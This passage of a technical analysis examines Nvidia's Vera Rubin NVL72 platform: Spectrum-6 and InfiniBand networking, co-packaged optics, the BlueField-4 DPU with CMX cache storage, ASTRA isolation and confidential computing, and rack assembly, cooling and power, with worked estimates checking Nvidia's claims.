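In July, Nvidia claimed a smaller advantage of up to 1.6 times the performance of off-the-shelf Ethernet, and up to 95% network efficiency with more than 100,000 GPUs. If both figures come from the same comparison, off-the-shelf Ethernet would reach about 59% efficiency. That is close to the 63 to 68% of paths that random selection would use in the simple case of as many large transfers as paths. The 1.6-times figure doesn't contradict the threefold gain, because it measures bandwidth rather than completion time, which depends on the slowest transfer.

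### Spectrum-6 and networks with several planes

A Spectrum-6 chip has 512 lanes of 200 Gb/s each:

512 × 200 Gb/s = 102.4 Tb/s

This is twice the capacity of the previous generation. Operators can use the lanes as 512 separate ports or combine them, for example into 128 ports of 800 Gb/s. The number of ports determines how large a network can get. In a two-layer network, each switch in the lower layer uses half of its *k* ports for GPUs and the other half for switches in the upper layer. Each upper switch can reach *k* lower ones, so the network connects

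*k* × *k*/2 = 2 × (*k*/2)² GPUs

Chu and colleagues give the general formula for *L* layers as 2 × (*k*/2)ᴸ. A switch with many slow ports therefore allows a much larger network than one with a few fast ports. To keep the full bandwidth, each GPU divides its 1.6 Tb/s among several parallel networks, called planes.

| Ports per switch | Planes | GPUs with two layers | GPUs with three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
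| 64 × 1.6 Tb/s | 1 | 2,048 | 65,536 |
| 128 × 800 Gb/s | 2 | 8,192 | 524,288 |
| 512 × 200 Gb/s | 8 | 131,072 | 33,554,432 |

With eight planes, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs only two layers of switches instead of three or more. This saves switches as well as time. In a two-layer network, each GPU connection uses three switch ports, one facing the GPU and two on the link between the layers. In a three-layer network it uses five. The ratio of 5 to 3 is about 1.7, which matches Nvidia's claim that multiplane networks need 1.7 times fewer switches. A GPU also loses only an eighth of its bandwidth if a link fails.

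The drawback is that each GPU's fibers have to fan out to eight different switches, and sorting them normally requires separate boxes and patch panels.

### Co-packaged optics

Electrical signals at these speeds fade within a few meters of copper, so most links between racks use light in glass fibers. In most data centers, a pluggable transceiver at each end converts between electrical signals and light. This module is about the size of a finger, contains its own lasers, and slides into the front of the switch.

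According to Nvidia's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency*, a 200 Gb/s electrical signal loses up to 22 decibels crossing the circuit board from the switch chip to the optical module, which can leave less than 1% of its power. The module needs a signal processor to restore the signal, and often draws 30 watts. Co-packaged optics move the conversion between electrical and optical signals into the switch chip's own package. The loss falls to about 4 decibels, which leaves 40% of the power, and the conversion takes as little as 9 watts. Nvidia's claim of "64x better signal integrity" appears to describe this same reduction in loss, since a difference of 18 decibels is a factor of about 63.

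The converters are called optical engines. In each, laser light passes a microscopic silicon ring that removes some of the light, and a changing voltage controls how much. The lasers are outside the package in replaceable modules, away from the heat of the switch chip. A single-chip Spectrum-6 switch has 16 of these modules with eight lasers each, for a total of 128 lasers, or one for every four of its 512 lanes.

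A figure in Aubrey's post lists 32 engines at 1.6 Tb/s each, which adds up to only half of the chip's 102.4 Tb/s. A more detailed post by Nvidia resolves the discrepancy. Each Spectrum engine has 16 lanes for sending and 16 for receiving:

32 engines × 16 lanes × 200 Gb/s = 102.4 Tb/s each way

Each engine therefore carries 3.2 Tb/s in each direction, as Chu and colleagues also report. Nvidia's InfiniBand switches use the 1.6 Tb/s engine, so the figure probably reflects a mix-up between the two.

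Nvidia's earlier post claims a 3.5-fold reduction in power, and the company now advertises a fivefold reduction per 1.6 Tb/s port. Nvidia's own figures of 30 and 9 watts give a factor of 3.3, which matches the 70% saving that Chu and colleagues calculate. These figures cover only the optics. Chu and colleagues estimate that in a three-layer cluster of NVL8 machines, co-packaged optics save about 10% of the networking equipment's power but only 1% of the cluster's. The share may be higher with the NVL72, which has twice the scale-out bandwidth per GPU. The headline of a June TechNews article about the cloud company Lambda, *每機櫃可省 3kW 功耗！Lambda 開箱輝達首款 CPO 交換器* (2026), gives a saving of 3 kilowatts per rack. If that means a Blackwell GPU rack, the saving is a little over 2% of the rack's power.

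Reliability may be the better argument, because a single failing link can interrupt a training run on thousands of GPUs. Nvidia claims ten times longer between incidents. Chu and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Meta with strong results over 15 million port-hours, or roughly 15 switches running for 11 months, but want more evidence from the field. Repairs could also be harder, because Nvidia solders Spectrum's optical engines into the switch package, whereas a technician can replace a pluggable transceiver in minutes.

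Nvidia sells Spectrum-6 in both forms:

| Switch | Spectrum-6 chips | Capacity | Optics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SN6600 | 1 | 102.4 Tb/s | Pluggable |
| SN6810 | 1 | 102.4 Tb/s | Co-packaged |
| SN6800 | 4 | 409.6 Tb/s | Co-packaged |

The SN6800 sorts the fibers for several planes inside its case, which removes much of the cabling problem. Chu and colleagues still expect the pluggable version to be more common. In *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2026) explain the general appeal of pluggable transceivers: they are relatively cheap, technicians know them, and common standards let customers mix suppliers.

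### InfiniBand as the alternative

Customers can also connect Vera Rubin racks with Quantum-X800, Nvidia's InfiniBand switches. ConnectX-9 works with both networks. Each switch has four 28.8 Tb/s chips and 144 ports of 800 Gb/s, for a total of 115.2 Tb/s. The Q3400 uses pluggable optics, and the Q3450 uses co-packaged optics. Like the NVLink switches, these switches can use SHARP to add up numbers as they pass through the network.

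InfiniBand networks need a third layer of switches at smaller cluster sizes than Ethernet networks do. With two planes, which Chu and colleagues expect to be the usual design, 144-port switches connect up to 10,368 GPUs in two layers and 746,496 in three. InfiniBand was the more popular choice for earlier Nvidia systems, but the company is now promoting Ethernet heavily. According to Chu and colleagues, Quantum-X800 InfiniBand switches appeal more to specialized AI clouds than to the largest cloud companies.

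### What customers have installed

Nvidia announced in July that CoreWeave's Vera Rubin network uses the SN6600-LD, a liquid-cooled, pluggable switch. Each switch rack has a capacity of 1.64 petabits per second, which corresponds to 16 switches. An NVL72 can send 115 terabits per second, so one switch rack could serve as the lower layer for about seven NVL72s. Nebius is also installing Spectrum-6, and Nvidia names Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceXAI and Tesla among the other early customers.

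Google uses ConnectX-9 in its Vera Rubin racks but connects them through its own network, Virgo. Chu and colleagues expected Meta to use switches with Broadcom chips. Spectrum-6 is therefore the easiest of the six chips to replace, so its contribution would be the easiest to measure, by running the same job on the same racks and NICs with two kinds of switch. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

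Co-packaged optics are at an earlier stage. StorageReview reported in August that the Ethernet version was in full production, and Nvidia lists CoreWeave, Lambda, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as its first adopters. The largest known installation uses older GPUs. On November 16, Lambda announced that it had connected more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs in Quebec (Rojas, 2026, *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*). The companies call it the first large-scale deployment of co-packaged optics. The switches have 144 ports, which matches the InfiniBand Q3450 but neither Spectrum model. As of early December 2026, no public report appears to describe a Vera Rubin cluster running on co-packaged Spectrum-6 switches.

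### Links between sites

Some companies want to train one model in several data centers, because no single site has enough power. Google says its network can join nearly a million Rubin GPUs across sites. Distance makes congestion much harder to control. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel through a kilometer of fiber, so a congestion warning from a switch 100 kilometers away takes half a millisecond to arrive, and in that time an 800 Gb/s port sends another 50 MB.

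Nvidia's Spectrum-XGS adjusts congestion control to the distance between sites. Nvidia claims 1.9 times the throughput across several sites, and its *The Network Defines the AI Data Center* links the figure to NCCL. Neither source gives the distance or the network used for comparison.

Better congestion control can't shorten the delay caused by distance. If R1's experts were spread over two sites 100 kilometers apart, the 116 transfers for each token would take at least 58 milliseconds, limiting a user to about 17 tokens per second without speculative decoding. Distance slows training less, because the sites can exchange their results in large batches and keep computing while they do.

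## BlueField-4: storage, isolation and security

A cloud provider that rents out Vera Rubin hardware often gives a customer, or tenant, whole compute trays as "bare metal", with none of the provider's software between the tenant's operating system and the machine. This makes the most of the GPUs, but a tenant with full control of a tray could change its network settings and try to reach other tenants' data. The provider therefore needs to run its controls where the tenant can't change them.

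A data processing unit (DPU) is a separate computer inside the server, with its own processor, memory and operating system, that runs the networking, storage and security services. These services don't take CPU time from the tenant's software, and the tenant's software does not control them. In Nvidia's reference design, each compute tray has one BlueField-4 DPU, for a total of 18 in a rack.

A BlueField-4 can imitate a local flash drive, according to Nvidia's datasheet for the chip. When the tenant's program reads a file from this drive, the DPU fetches the data over the network and passes it to the program. The provider can add, remove or encrypt storage without installing anything on the tenant's machine.

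### Two existing chips in one package

Nvidia designed BlueField-3, the previous generation, as a single custom chip. For BlueField-4 it reused the die of the Grace CPU, with 64 cores active, and packaged it with a ConnectX-9, as Chu and colleagues describe. Aubrey compares the two generations:

| | BlueField-3 | BlueField-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Network speed, each way | 400 Gb/s | 800 Gb/s |
| CPU cores | 16 | 64 |
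| Memory | 32 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 75 GB/s | 250 GB/s |
| Encryption of network traffic | 400 Gb/s | 800 Gb/s |
| Storage requests of 4 KB per second | 10 million | 20 million |

Aubrey says computing power has increased sixfold, so each core is about 1.5 times as fast as before. Handling 20 million 4 KB storage requests per second takes about 82 GB/s, close to the network port's limit of 100 GB/s.

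The DPU's memory is too slow to hold all of the port's traffic at full speed. The port can move 200 GB/s, counting both directions. Writing all of that to memory and reading it out again would take 400 GB/s of bandwidth, and the memory has 250 GB/s. Much of the traffic therefore has to bypass the memory. Software on the Grace cores sets the rules, and dedicated circuits encrypt, filter and forward the data.

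### Why a KV cache outlives the request

A chatbot can delete a conversation's KV cache after answering and recompute it if the user writes again. Recomputing is wasteful for an agent, which may return hundreds of times with the same context plus a few new lines. CPU memory can hold the agent's cache during short waits, but may fill up if many agents wait hours, for instance for a person's approval. In a November post on memory, Nvidia (2026) lists an idle session's cache among the wasteful uses of HBM. *More Performance From Every Byte* (Elmeleegy, 2026) reports that HBM capacity per GPU rose only about 3% from Blackwell Ultra to Rubin, so more HBM won't solve the problem soon.

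Agents can also share caches. A token's keys and values depend on all the text before it, so two requests can use the same cache up to the first point where their texts differ. Suppose 1,000 agents start with the same 50,000-token manual. For DeepSeek-R1, computing the manual's cache takes about 0.46 seconds on one Rubin GPU at peak rates, so sharing one copy saves nearly 460 seconds of GPU time. If the first line of the manual changes, the GPU has to compute the manual's cache again.

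On January 5, Nvidia (2026) announced the Inference Context Memory Storage Platform, a product for storing these caches, which it renamed CMX in March. CMX consists of flash storage that many racks share over Ethernet.

### From HBM to shared flash

Anschel, Zilberstein and their colleagues at Nvidia divide the places a cache can be stored into numbered tiers. CMX goes between the third and the fourth, so they call it G3.5. The last column shows how many 3.5 GB caches would fit, each for a 100,000-token context in R1.

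| Tier | Location | Access time | Room for R1 caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | HBM4 on the GPU | Nanoseconds | About 5,800 per rack |
| G2 | CPU memory | 10–100 nanoseconds | About 15,000 per rack |
| G3 | Flash drives in the rack | Microseconds | Depends on the drives |
| G3.5 | CMX flash, shared by several racks | Not given | About 286,000 per petabyte |
| G4 | General shared storage | Milliseconds | Depends on the system |

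Nvidia's access times are only rough, since accessing HBM actually takes several hundred nanoseconds. Anschel and colleagues promise petabytes of CMX storage for each pod, a group of racks that share a network.

A cache moves through the tiers like this:

1. While the model writes, the cache stays in HBM. When the agent pauses, Nvidia's serving software, Dynamo, decides which blocks of the cache to move and where.
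2. A transfer library called NIXL sends blocks for long-term use to a CMX storage node. Only new blocks have to go. If the agent's last step added 1,000 tokens, that is 35 MB for R1.
3. The storage node adds checksums, encrypts the blocks and writes them to flash.
4. When the agent is about to continue, Dynamo finds the stored blocks that match the start of its text. It loads them into CPU memory or HBM before decode begins.
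5. The GPU runs prefill on the new text only.

General-purpose storage systems keep several copies of their data and regularly check that the copies agree. CMX skips most of this work because the GPU can recompute lost caches from the text if a drive fails.

Two different processors in this system share the BlueField-4 name. The DPU in the compute tray requests the data, while the storage node contains a BlueField-4 STX, which has Vera cores instead of Grace cores, according to Nvidia's June overview of CMX. In January, Anschel and colleagues described the storage node as having a 64-core Grace CPU.

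Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches BlueField-4 STX storage architecture for agentic AI at GTC 2026* reports that this route avoids delay by bypassing the host CPU. In Vera Rubin, it probably bypasses only the CPU's cores, since network data still passes through the Vera chip on its way to the GPUs.

### Fetching or recomputing

A BlueField-4 receives at most 100 GB/s, so loading a 100,000-token cache takes:

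3.5 GB ÷ 100 GB/s = 35 ms

That is a best case, which assumes the port is free and the flash is fast enough to saturate it. The table compares this best case with recomputing the cache on one Rubin GPU at peak rates, with weights in NVFP4 and attention in FP8.

| Context | Cache | Fetching | Recomputing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 0.35 GB | 3.5 ms | 35 ms | 10 |
| 50,000 tokens | 1.8 GB | 18 ms | 460 ms | 26 |
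| 100,000 tokens | 3.5 GB | 35 ms | 1,600 ms | 47 |

Fetching the cache becomes more attractive as the context grows, because its size grows in proportion to the length of the text, while attention computation grows with the square of that length.

CMX mainly saves computing capacity, and the user may not notice a difference in speed. If all 72 GPUs in a rack shared the prefill perfectly, they would finish the arithmetic in 22 milliseconds, faster than the fetch. But they would still use 1.6 seconds of GPU time in total, which could have gone to other requests.

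With conventional attention instead of DeepSeek's compression, the cache would be 200 GB and would take 2 seconds to fetch, longer than the roughly 1.4 seconds needed to recompute it at peak rates. Models whose attention heads share keys and values fall between these two cases.

The four GPUs in a tray share one BlueField-4. If all four fetch a cache at once, each waits 140 milliseconds. A rack can load about 514 of these caches per second, but it would need to load 580 per second if 5,800 agents each paused once every ten seconds and all their caches went to CMX. During short pauses, it is therefore better to keep caches in CPU memory, from which they load in 4 to 13 milliseconds.

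### "Up to 5x"

In January Nvidia claimed that its context storage increases tokens per second by up to five times and is up to five times as power-efficient. In March, Nvidia (2026) repeated the tokens-per-second figure but gave only a fourfold gain in energy efficiency for the storage architecture behind CMX. The June overview repeated both January figures.

The baseline is "traditional storage", which VentureBeat describes as storage run by ordinary CPUs. Nvidia's announcements and overview don't specify the model, context length, storage system or share of requests that found a stored cache. They also don't compare CMX with keeping the caches in CPU memory.

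A fivefold gain in throughput is possible if the baseline often has to recompute. Suppose an agent writes 500 tokens per step with R1 on a rack whose memory is full. Each GPU then serves about 80 agents and needs 15 milliseconds to write one token for each, so a step takes about 0.09 seconds of GPU time. Recomputing the context first would add 1.6 seconds. If about one step in four required this, the average GPU time per step would be five times as high. A system that rarely recomputes or waits for its caches would gain almost nothing from CMX.

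According to the June overview, the efficiency claim applies only to "KV cache operations", not to the whole system. If this storage used 5% of a site's power, making it five times as efficient would save 4% of the site's total power.

As of early December 2026, no outside measurement of CMX appears to be public. IBM, Supermicro and Nvidia designed a related test that compares recomputing caches with loading them from IBM's ordinary shared storage, partly to establish such storage as a "viable G4-tier KV cache platform". If ordinary storage is good enough for many services, the case for a special tier is weaker. Chu and colleagues also think the industry has greatly overestimated how many flash drives CMX will need.

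Nvidia named CoreWeave, Lambda, Mistral AI, Nebius and Oracle among the companies planning to use the system, and expected storage companies such as Dell, NetApp and VAST Data to offer it in the second half of 2026.

### ASTRA: the provider's control over the network

A tray's BlueField-4 connects it to users and storage, and eight ConnectX-9 chips connect its GPUs to other racks. In earlier systems, the DPU protected only the connection to users and storage, while software on the host configured the network chips for the GPUs. A bare-metal tenant controls the host, so the provider could not fully trust those settings.

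Nvidia's remedy is ASTRA, the Advanced Secure Trusted Resource Architecture. In a post on the design, Nvidia describes a dedicated connection from the BlueField-4 to each ConnectX-9. If a provider rents neighboring trays to tenants A and B, it works like this:

1. The provider's software on the BlueField-4 decides which trays belong to whom.
2. The BlueField-4 writes the matching rules into the ConnectX-9 chips.
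3. If a program of tenant A tries to send data to tenant B's tray, the ConnectX-9 blocks it.
4. Tenant A can't remove the rule, even as administrator of the machine, because the host has no access to the management functions.

The eight ConnectX-9 chips, not the BlueField-4, carry the GPUs' data. Together they carry eight times as much data as the BlueField-4 could handle, so it sends them only instructions.

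The BlueField-4 can also monitor the tenant's system for attacks without running inside it. On May 31, Nvidia (2026) claimed that its Argus software detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than "existing agentless runtime solutions", but did not name any.

Putting all network control in the BlueField-4 makes a tray easier to manage, but an attacker who broke into the DPU could change the rules for every network connection of the tray. The provider has to trust Nvidia's firmware in the DPU and the network chips, as well as its own software there.

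### Confidential computing: protection from the provider

ASTRA protects the provider and its other customers from a tenant, but it doesn't stop the provider from reading the tenant's data. The NVL72 has confidential computing for that purpose, which keeps programs and data in a trusted execution environment that even the machine's operator can't look into.

Earlier Nvidia GPUs already had this feature, but Grace did not support it. Vera does, so the protected area can now cover the CPUs and GPUs of a whole rack. Aubrey lists the protection for each path:

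| Path | Protection |
|---|---|
| CPU to GPU, and CPU to CPU | NVLink-C2C encryption |
| GPU to GPU | NVLink encryption |
| To and from PCIe devices | PCIe IDE, which encrypts the data and detects changes to it |

A further standard, TDISP, establishes whether a PCIe device can be trusted before it handles protected data.

Encryption on the links stops someone from reading data off the rack's cables, but the chips at both ends still have to decrypt the data to compute with it. This probably includes the NVLink switches, since they need the decrypted numbers to add them up with SHARP. Aubrey doesn't explain how the rack protects data in the memory chips. This matters most for Vera, because its memory modules are removable.

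Confidential computing may be hard to combine with CMX. A KV cache is derived from the user's text and can reveal what the text was about. BlueField-4 processors encrypt the stored caches, but the provider controls those processors. A tenant who doesn't trust the provider would want the CPU or GPU to encrypt the cache before it leaves the protected area. Confidential computing may also be hard to combine with Argus, because a provider can't easily inspect workloads it isn't supposed to see.

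Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises "near-native performance" for the protected rack. Encryption would noticeably slow decode only if it added a large delay to each transfer. If it added 0.1 microseconds to each of R1's 116 transfers per token, a token would take about 12 microseconds longer, or about 0.1% of the 10 milliseconds available at 100 tokens per second. Prefill depends more on bandwidth, so it would slow down more if encryption reduced NVLink's usable bandwidth. Nvidia's claim can be verified only by testing the same rack with the protection on and off.

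### What attestation proves

A tenant can't see from a distance whether the protection is on. Attestation provides evidence, usually in these steps:

1. The tenant sends the chip a random number, so that it can't reply with an old answer.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of its firmware and settings. It signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key that it never reveals.
3. The tenant, or a service acting for the tenant, checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved ones.
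4. If everything matches, the tenant sends the keys that unlock the model and the data.

According to Aubrey, this covers the NVL72's CPUs, GPUs, network chips, firmware, drivers and the running program. Nvidia supplies the approved fingerprints and runs a cloud service that checks them. Customers can also run the check without an outside connection.

A successful check shows that genuine chips are running approved software, but that software may still have security holes. Proving that all the chips belong to the same rack is harder. An NVL72 has a total of 144 GPUs, CPUs and NVLink switch chips, not counting the network chips. In a relay attack, a manipulated device forwards the tenant's request to a genuine device elsewhere and returns its valid response. In a substitution attack, someone replaces the device the tenant meant to use with a different one.

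Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, presented both attacks as reasons to bind separate components into one trusted system. The summary of their June talk lists this binding among the standards problems they had met, along with inconsistent implementations and gaps in the rules for what a verifier should accept. In January, Aubrey had described the rack as a single trust domain without mentioning these problems.

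If everything works, the tenant no longer has to trust the provider's staff with its data. It still has to trust Nvidia, which designed the chips, signs their firmware and supplies the fingerprints for checking them. The tenant also depends on the provider to keep the machine running, because encryption can't stop anyone from switching it off.

Cloud companies adopting Nvidia's confidential computing include CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and IBM Cloud, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. The article does not list Amazon, Google or Oracle.

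### Many racks may not have a BlueField-4

Nvidia calls BlueField-4 one of the platform's six chips, but Chu and colleagues expected in February that only CoreWeave and some smaller cloud companies would use it in their racks. The largest cloud companies have their own DPUs, which already run their management software, and most of them left BlueField-3 out of their Blackwell racks too. Chu and colleagues expected them to install their own module or a plain ConnectX-9, which is cheaper. The BlueField-4 module is one of the few parts of the tray that Nvidia lets customers replace, if the replacement has the same shape and connectors.

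What a rack loses depends on the replacement:

| Function | Provider's own DPU | Plain ConnectX-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to users and storage | Remains | Remains |
| Services separate from the host | Remain, with the provider's software | Lost |
| ASTRA | Lost, unless the provider builds an equivalent | Lost |
| Access to CMX | Needs other hardware or software in the tray | Needs other software in the tray |
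| Encryption on NVLink and NVLink-C2C | Remains | Remains |
| Local flash drives | Remain | Remain |

A tray without a BlueField-4 would still have its drives, because Vera Rubin connects them to the ConnectX-9 chips. In the Blackwell racks, BlueField-3 managed them. The tray could in principle also reach CMX storage nodes, because these use standard storage protocols, but Nvidia's overview describes only trays that have a BlueField-4.

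If a plain ConnectX-9 replaces BlueField-4, the Vera CPUs have to run the network and storage services, but the model's arithmetic, its memory and the traffic between GPUs don't slow down. By Phoronix's averages, a Vera core is about a third faster than a Grace core, so BlueField-4's 64 Grace cores, when fully busy, do the work of about 48 Vera cores, or 27% of the 176 in a tray. Most services would need far fewer. The provider would also have to keep its own software on the host to protect those services, so it could no longer safely give tenants the bare machine.

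## How the rack is assembled, cooled, powered and repaired

A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack holds 18 compute trays and nine switch trays. Each compute tray has two Superchips, and BlueField-4 is one of its ten modules. A copper-cable backplane at the rear connects the compute trays to the switch trays, and four shelves of power supplies feed the rack. A complete rack weighs about 1.8 tonnes and is fragile, so it needs special transport and a data center prepared for the load, according to ServerNews' *Фото дня* (2026), which covered Microsoft's receipt of one in August.

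### How circuit boards replaced the cables

Chu and colleagues describe these modules in each compute tray:

| Module | Number | Position | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superchip board | 2 | Back | One Vera CPU with its memory, two Rubin GPUs |
| Network board | 4 | Front, left and right | Two ConnectX-9 chips, two network ports, a slot for a flash drive |
| Midplane | 1 | Middle | Wiring and connectors between the front and back modules |
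| BlueField-4 module | 1 | Front center | The DPU with its memory and a flash drive |
| Power module | 1 | Front center | Converters that supply the front modules |
| Management module | 1 | Front center | Chips for monitoring, control and security |

The modules plug into the midplane through rigid connectors. The GB200 and GB300 trays used cables for many of these connections, and the cables were a major source of faults during assembly. The network chips were at the back of the tray and their ports were at the front. Signals between the chips and ports ran at 200 gigabits per second per lane, too fast for a long path through a circuit board, so they traveled through cables above the board. Workers could easily scratch these cables or damage their ends while fitting them into the crowded tray.

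Nvidia solved this by moving the network chips to the front, next to their ports, so the fast signal travels only a short distance. The slower PCIe signal, at 64 gigabits per second per lane, travels the longer distance of about 50 centimeters. A slower signal loses less power in a circuit board because at high frequencies, current crowds into the surface of the copper, where roughness adds resistance, and the insulating material absorbs more of the signal.

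Even the PCIe signal needs smoother copper and better insulation than Blackwell's boards had. Chu and colleagues estimate that the area of high-grade circuit board is 2.3 times that of the GB300. They expect the savings from faster assembly and fewer defective trays to exceed the added cost.

The tray, which Nvidia calls "cable-free", has no data cables, but short cables carry power from the back of the tray to the middle. Each switch tray also has a cable to its management module, and the backplane still uses copper cables.

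Nvidia also plans to replace the backplane cables in Kyber, the rack for the later Rubin Ultra GPU, with a rigid board that connects 144 GPU packages. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra slips to 2028* reported in July that the rack had fallen more than a year behind. Li's *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (2026) reports that Nvidia denied any delay, and names the manufacture of the board as the possible bottleneck.

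### Assembly in five minutes or one

Nvidia has given several figures for how much faster the new tray is to assemble:

| Claim | Before | After | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang at CES, January | 2 hours | 5 minutes | 24 |
| Aubrey's launch post | Not given | Not given | Up to 18 |
| Nvidia, July | "Hours" | 1 minute | 120, if "hours" means two |

The second figure appears in WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, a reprint of Aubrey's post by an IT company that sells Nvidia systems. The blogger manishklach gives assembly times that would explain it, about 100 minutes for a GB300 tray and 5.5 minutes for a Vera Rubin tray. The one-minute figure comes from a July post by Nvidia. Assembling a rack's 18 trays would take 90 minutes at Huang's rate of five minutes per tray, or 18 minutes at one minute per tray, down from 36 hours.

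The figures may cover different steps. One minute for ten modules leaves six seconds for each, enough for a machine to do little more than push a finished module into place. Some of the work has also moved to an earlier stage, because the modules now arrive with the cold plates that cool the chips already attached, a step factories used to do while assembling the tray.

In February, only Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron could assemble the trays automatically, according to Chu and colleagues. Smaller manufacturers have to buy trays from these three or build them by hand, which should still be much easier than building a Blackwell tray.

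### Cooling with warm water

A Vera Rubin compute tray has no fans, unlike a Blackwell tray, where liquid removes about 85% of the heat and fans remove the rest. Coolant enters the Vera Rubin tray at the left rear, flows to branching pipes in the middle, passes through a cold plate on every module and leaves at the right rear. The cold plate on each GPU has channels 0.1 millimeters apart, compared with 0.15 on Blackwell, so more of its surface touches the liquid.

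The contact between the GPU and its cold plate seems to have been difficult to get right. In February, Chu and colleagues described a design with a two-part metal lid on the GPU and a layer of liquid metal above the lid, with gold plating to prevent corrosion. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Rubin, Rubin Ultra platforms facing design spec issues* later reported that the lid had warped in volume production and that Nvidia was switching to a one-part lid and a graphite layer. Nvidia does not appear to have confirmed this.

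The coolant can enter the rack at 45°C. At Hot Chips, Nvidia's speaker pointed out that a hot tub is usually at 39°C, ServeTheHome reported. Such warm water helps because of how a data center gets rid of heat:

1. A coolant distribution unit (CDU) pumps liquid through the racks and passes its heat to the building's water loop.
2. A dry cooler, which is a large outdoor radiator with fans, passes the heat from the water to the air. It can't cool the water below the temperature of the air.
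3. If the racks need colder water than that, a chiller has to cool it with a compressor, which takes much more electricity.

Heat transfer in both the CDU and the dry cooler needs a temperature difference. Suppose the CDU needs 3 degrees, as in a Schneider Electric design for GB300 racks, and the dry cooler needs 5. Racks that accept coolant at 45°C then need a chiller only when the outside air is above 37°C, while racks that need 30°C coolant require one above 22°C. For Vera Rubin, manishklach puts the limit for running without a chiller at about 40°C outside, which would leave only 5 degrees for both transfers.

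The 45°C limit carries over from Blackwell, according to Aubrey. But most Blackwell operators design for water at 20 to 30°C, according to Chu and colleagues. A few, such as the Australian company Firmus, run GB200 racks without chillers. Unlike Blackwell's, the Vera Rubin trays have no fans, so they don't need the separate loop of chilled water that Schneider's GB300 design has for air-cooled parts.

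Many operators will probably keep some chillers as a backup or for other equipment in the same hall. Using only dry coolers saves about $0.3 million per megawatt, or $30 million for a 100-megawatt site, since chillers cost roughly $0.5 million per megawatt and dry coolers $0.2 million.

Nvidia also claims that dry cooling saves millions of gallons of water per megawatt each year. This is correct for a site that would otherwise cool by evaporation. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so removing one megawatt this way evaporates about 13 million liters (3.5 million gallons) a year. A site whose chillers release heat through dry radiators would save almost no water.

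Warm coolant has a drawback, because it can absorb less heat before it gets too hot. The flow a rack needs is

flow = heat ÷ (4.18 kJ per kg and °C × temperature rise)

Chu and colleagues expect coolant to leave the rack at no more than 65°C. For plain water, this gives:

| Rack | Heat in the liquid | Coolant in and out | Flow per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, typical site | 110 kW | 20°C, 45°C | 63 liters |
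| Vera Rubin, cool water | 220 kW | 25°C, 65°C | 79 liters |
| Vera Rubin, warm water | 220 kW | 45°C, 65°C | 158 liters |

The value in the last row is 2.5 times that in the first, at the top of the range Chu and colleagues expect. Data centers therefore need wider pipes and stronger pumps. A CDU now serves about ten GB200 racks, but ten Vera Rubin racks can give off 2.2 megawatts of heat, slightly more than today's largest CDUs for a row of racks can handle.

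### From 480 volts to one

Electricity reaches a GPU in four steps:

1. The power shelves turn alternating current at 415 to 480 volts into direct current at 50 volts.
2. A busbar, a thick metal rail at the back of the rack, distributes it to the trays.
3. Converters on each Superchip board lower it to 12 volts.
4. Regulators beside the chips lower it to about 1 volt.

A rack that draws 220 kilowatts at 50 volts needs 4,400 amperes. Blackwell's busbar could carry 2,900 amperes, and the new one can carry more than 5,000. Because the rack has no fans, the busbar also needs liquid cooling.

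Blackwell trays converted power to 12 volts before it reached the board. A Vera Rubin Superchip board draws 4,800 watts, which is 400 amperes at 12 volts but 96 at 50 volts. Heat loss in a conductor grows with the square of the current, so the same path loses about 17 times less at 50 volts, since (400 ÷ 96)² ≈ 17.

The four power shelves can supply 110 kilowatts each, or 440 kilowatts in total, which is twice the rack's rated maximum. If one fails, the other three can supply 330 kilowatts, which leaves a margin for short peaks.

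Nvidia wants to raise the supply voltage to 800 volts DC, at which the same rack would draw only 275 amperes. *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* (Roach, 2026) reports that Nvidia demonstrated this in its laboratory in July. But the NVL72's trays accept only 50 volts, so the rack would still need converters and its heavy busbar.

### Why 20% more power buys less than 20% more speed

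A Rubin GPU can draw up to 2,300 watts, compared with 1,000 to 1,400 for Blackwell. Nvidia offers two standard power profiles for the same hardware. Max-Q limits each GPU to 1,800 watts, which Nvidia says gives the best performance per watt. Max-P allows the full 2,300 watts. Operators can also set their own limit.

Nvidia does not publish the power of the whole rack. The often-quoted 190 and 230 kilowatts both come from one analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 guide*. Chu and colleagues give 180 to 220 kilowatts, up from 120 to 140 for the Blackwell racks. Starting from their upper figure, the two profiles compare like this:

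| | Max-Q | Max-P | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 GPUs | 130 kW | 166 kW | 28% |
| Everything else | 54 kW | 54 kW | None |
| Whole rack | 184 kW | 220 kW | 20% |

Chu and colleagues write that the speed gain falls well short of 20%. One reason is that a chip needs a higher voltage to run at a higher clock speed. Its power grows with the clock speed and the square of the voltage, so power rises roughly with the cube of the clock speed. By this rule, 28% more power makes the GPU only about 8.5% faster. Work that waits for memory gains even less. Nvidia says both profiles reach the same peak clock speed, so Max-P helps only when heavy work would otherwise force the GPU to slow down.

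The better choice depends on whether power or GPUs are scarcer. With 100 megawatts for the racks alone, an operator could run 543 racks in Max-Q or 455 in Max-P. If Max-P makes each rack 8.5% faster, the Max-Q site still produces 10% more in total, but it needs 88 more racks. An operator with spare power and too few GPUs would choose Max-P.

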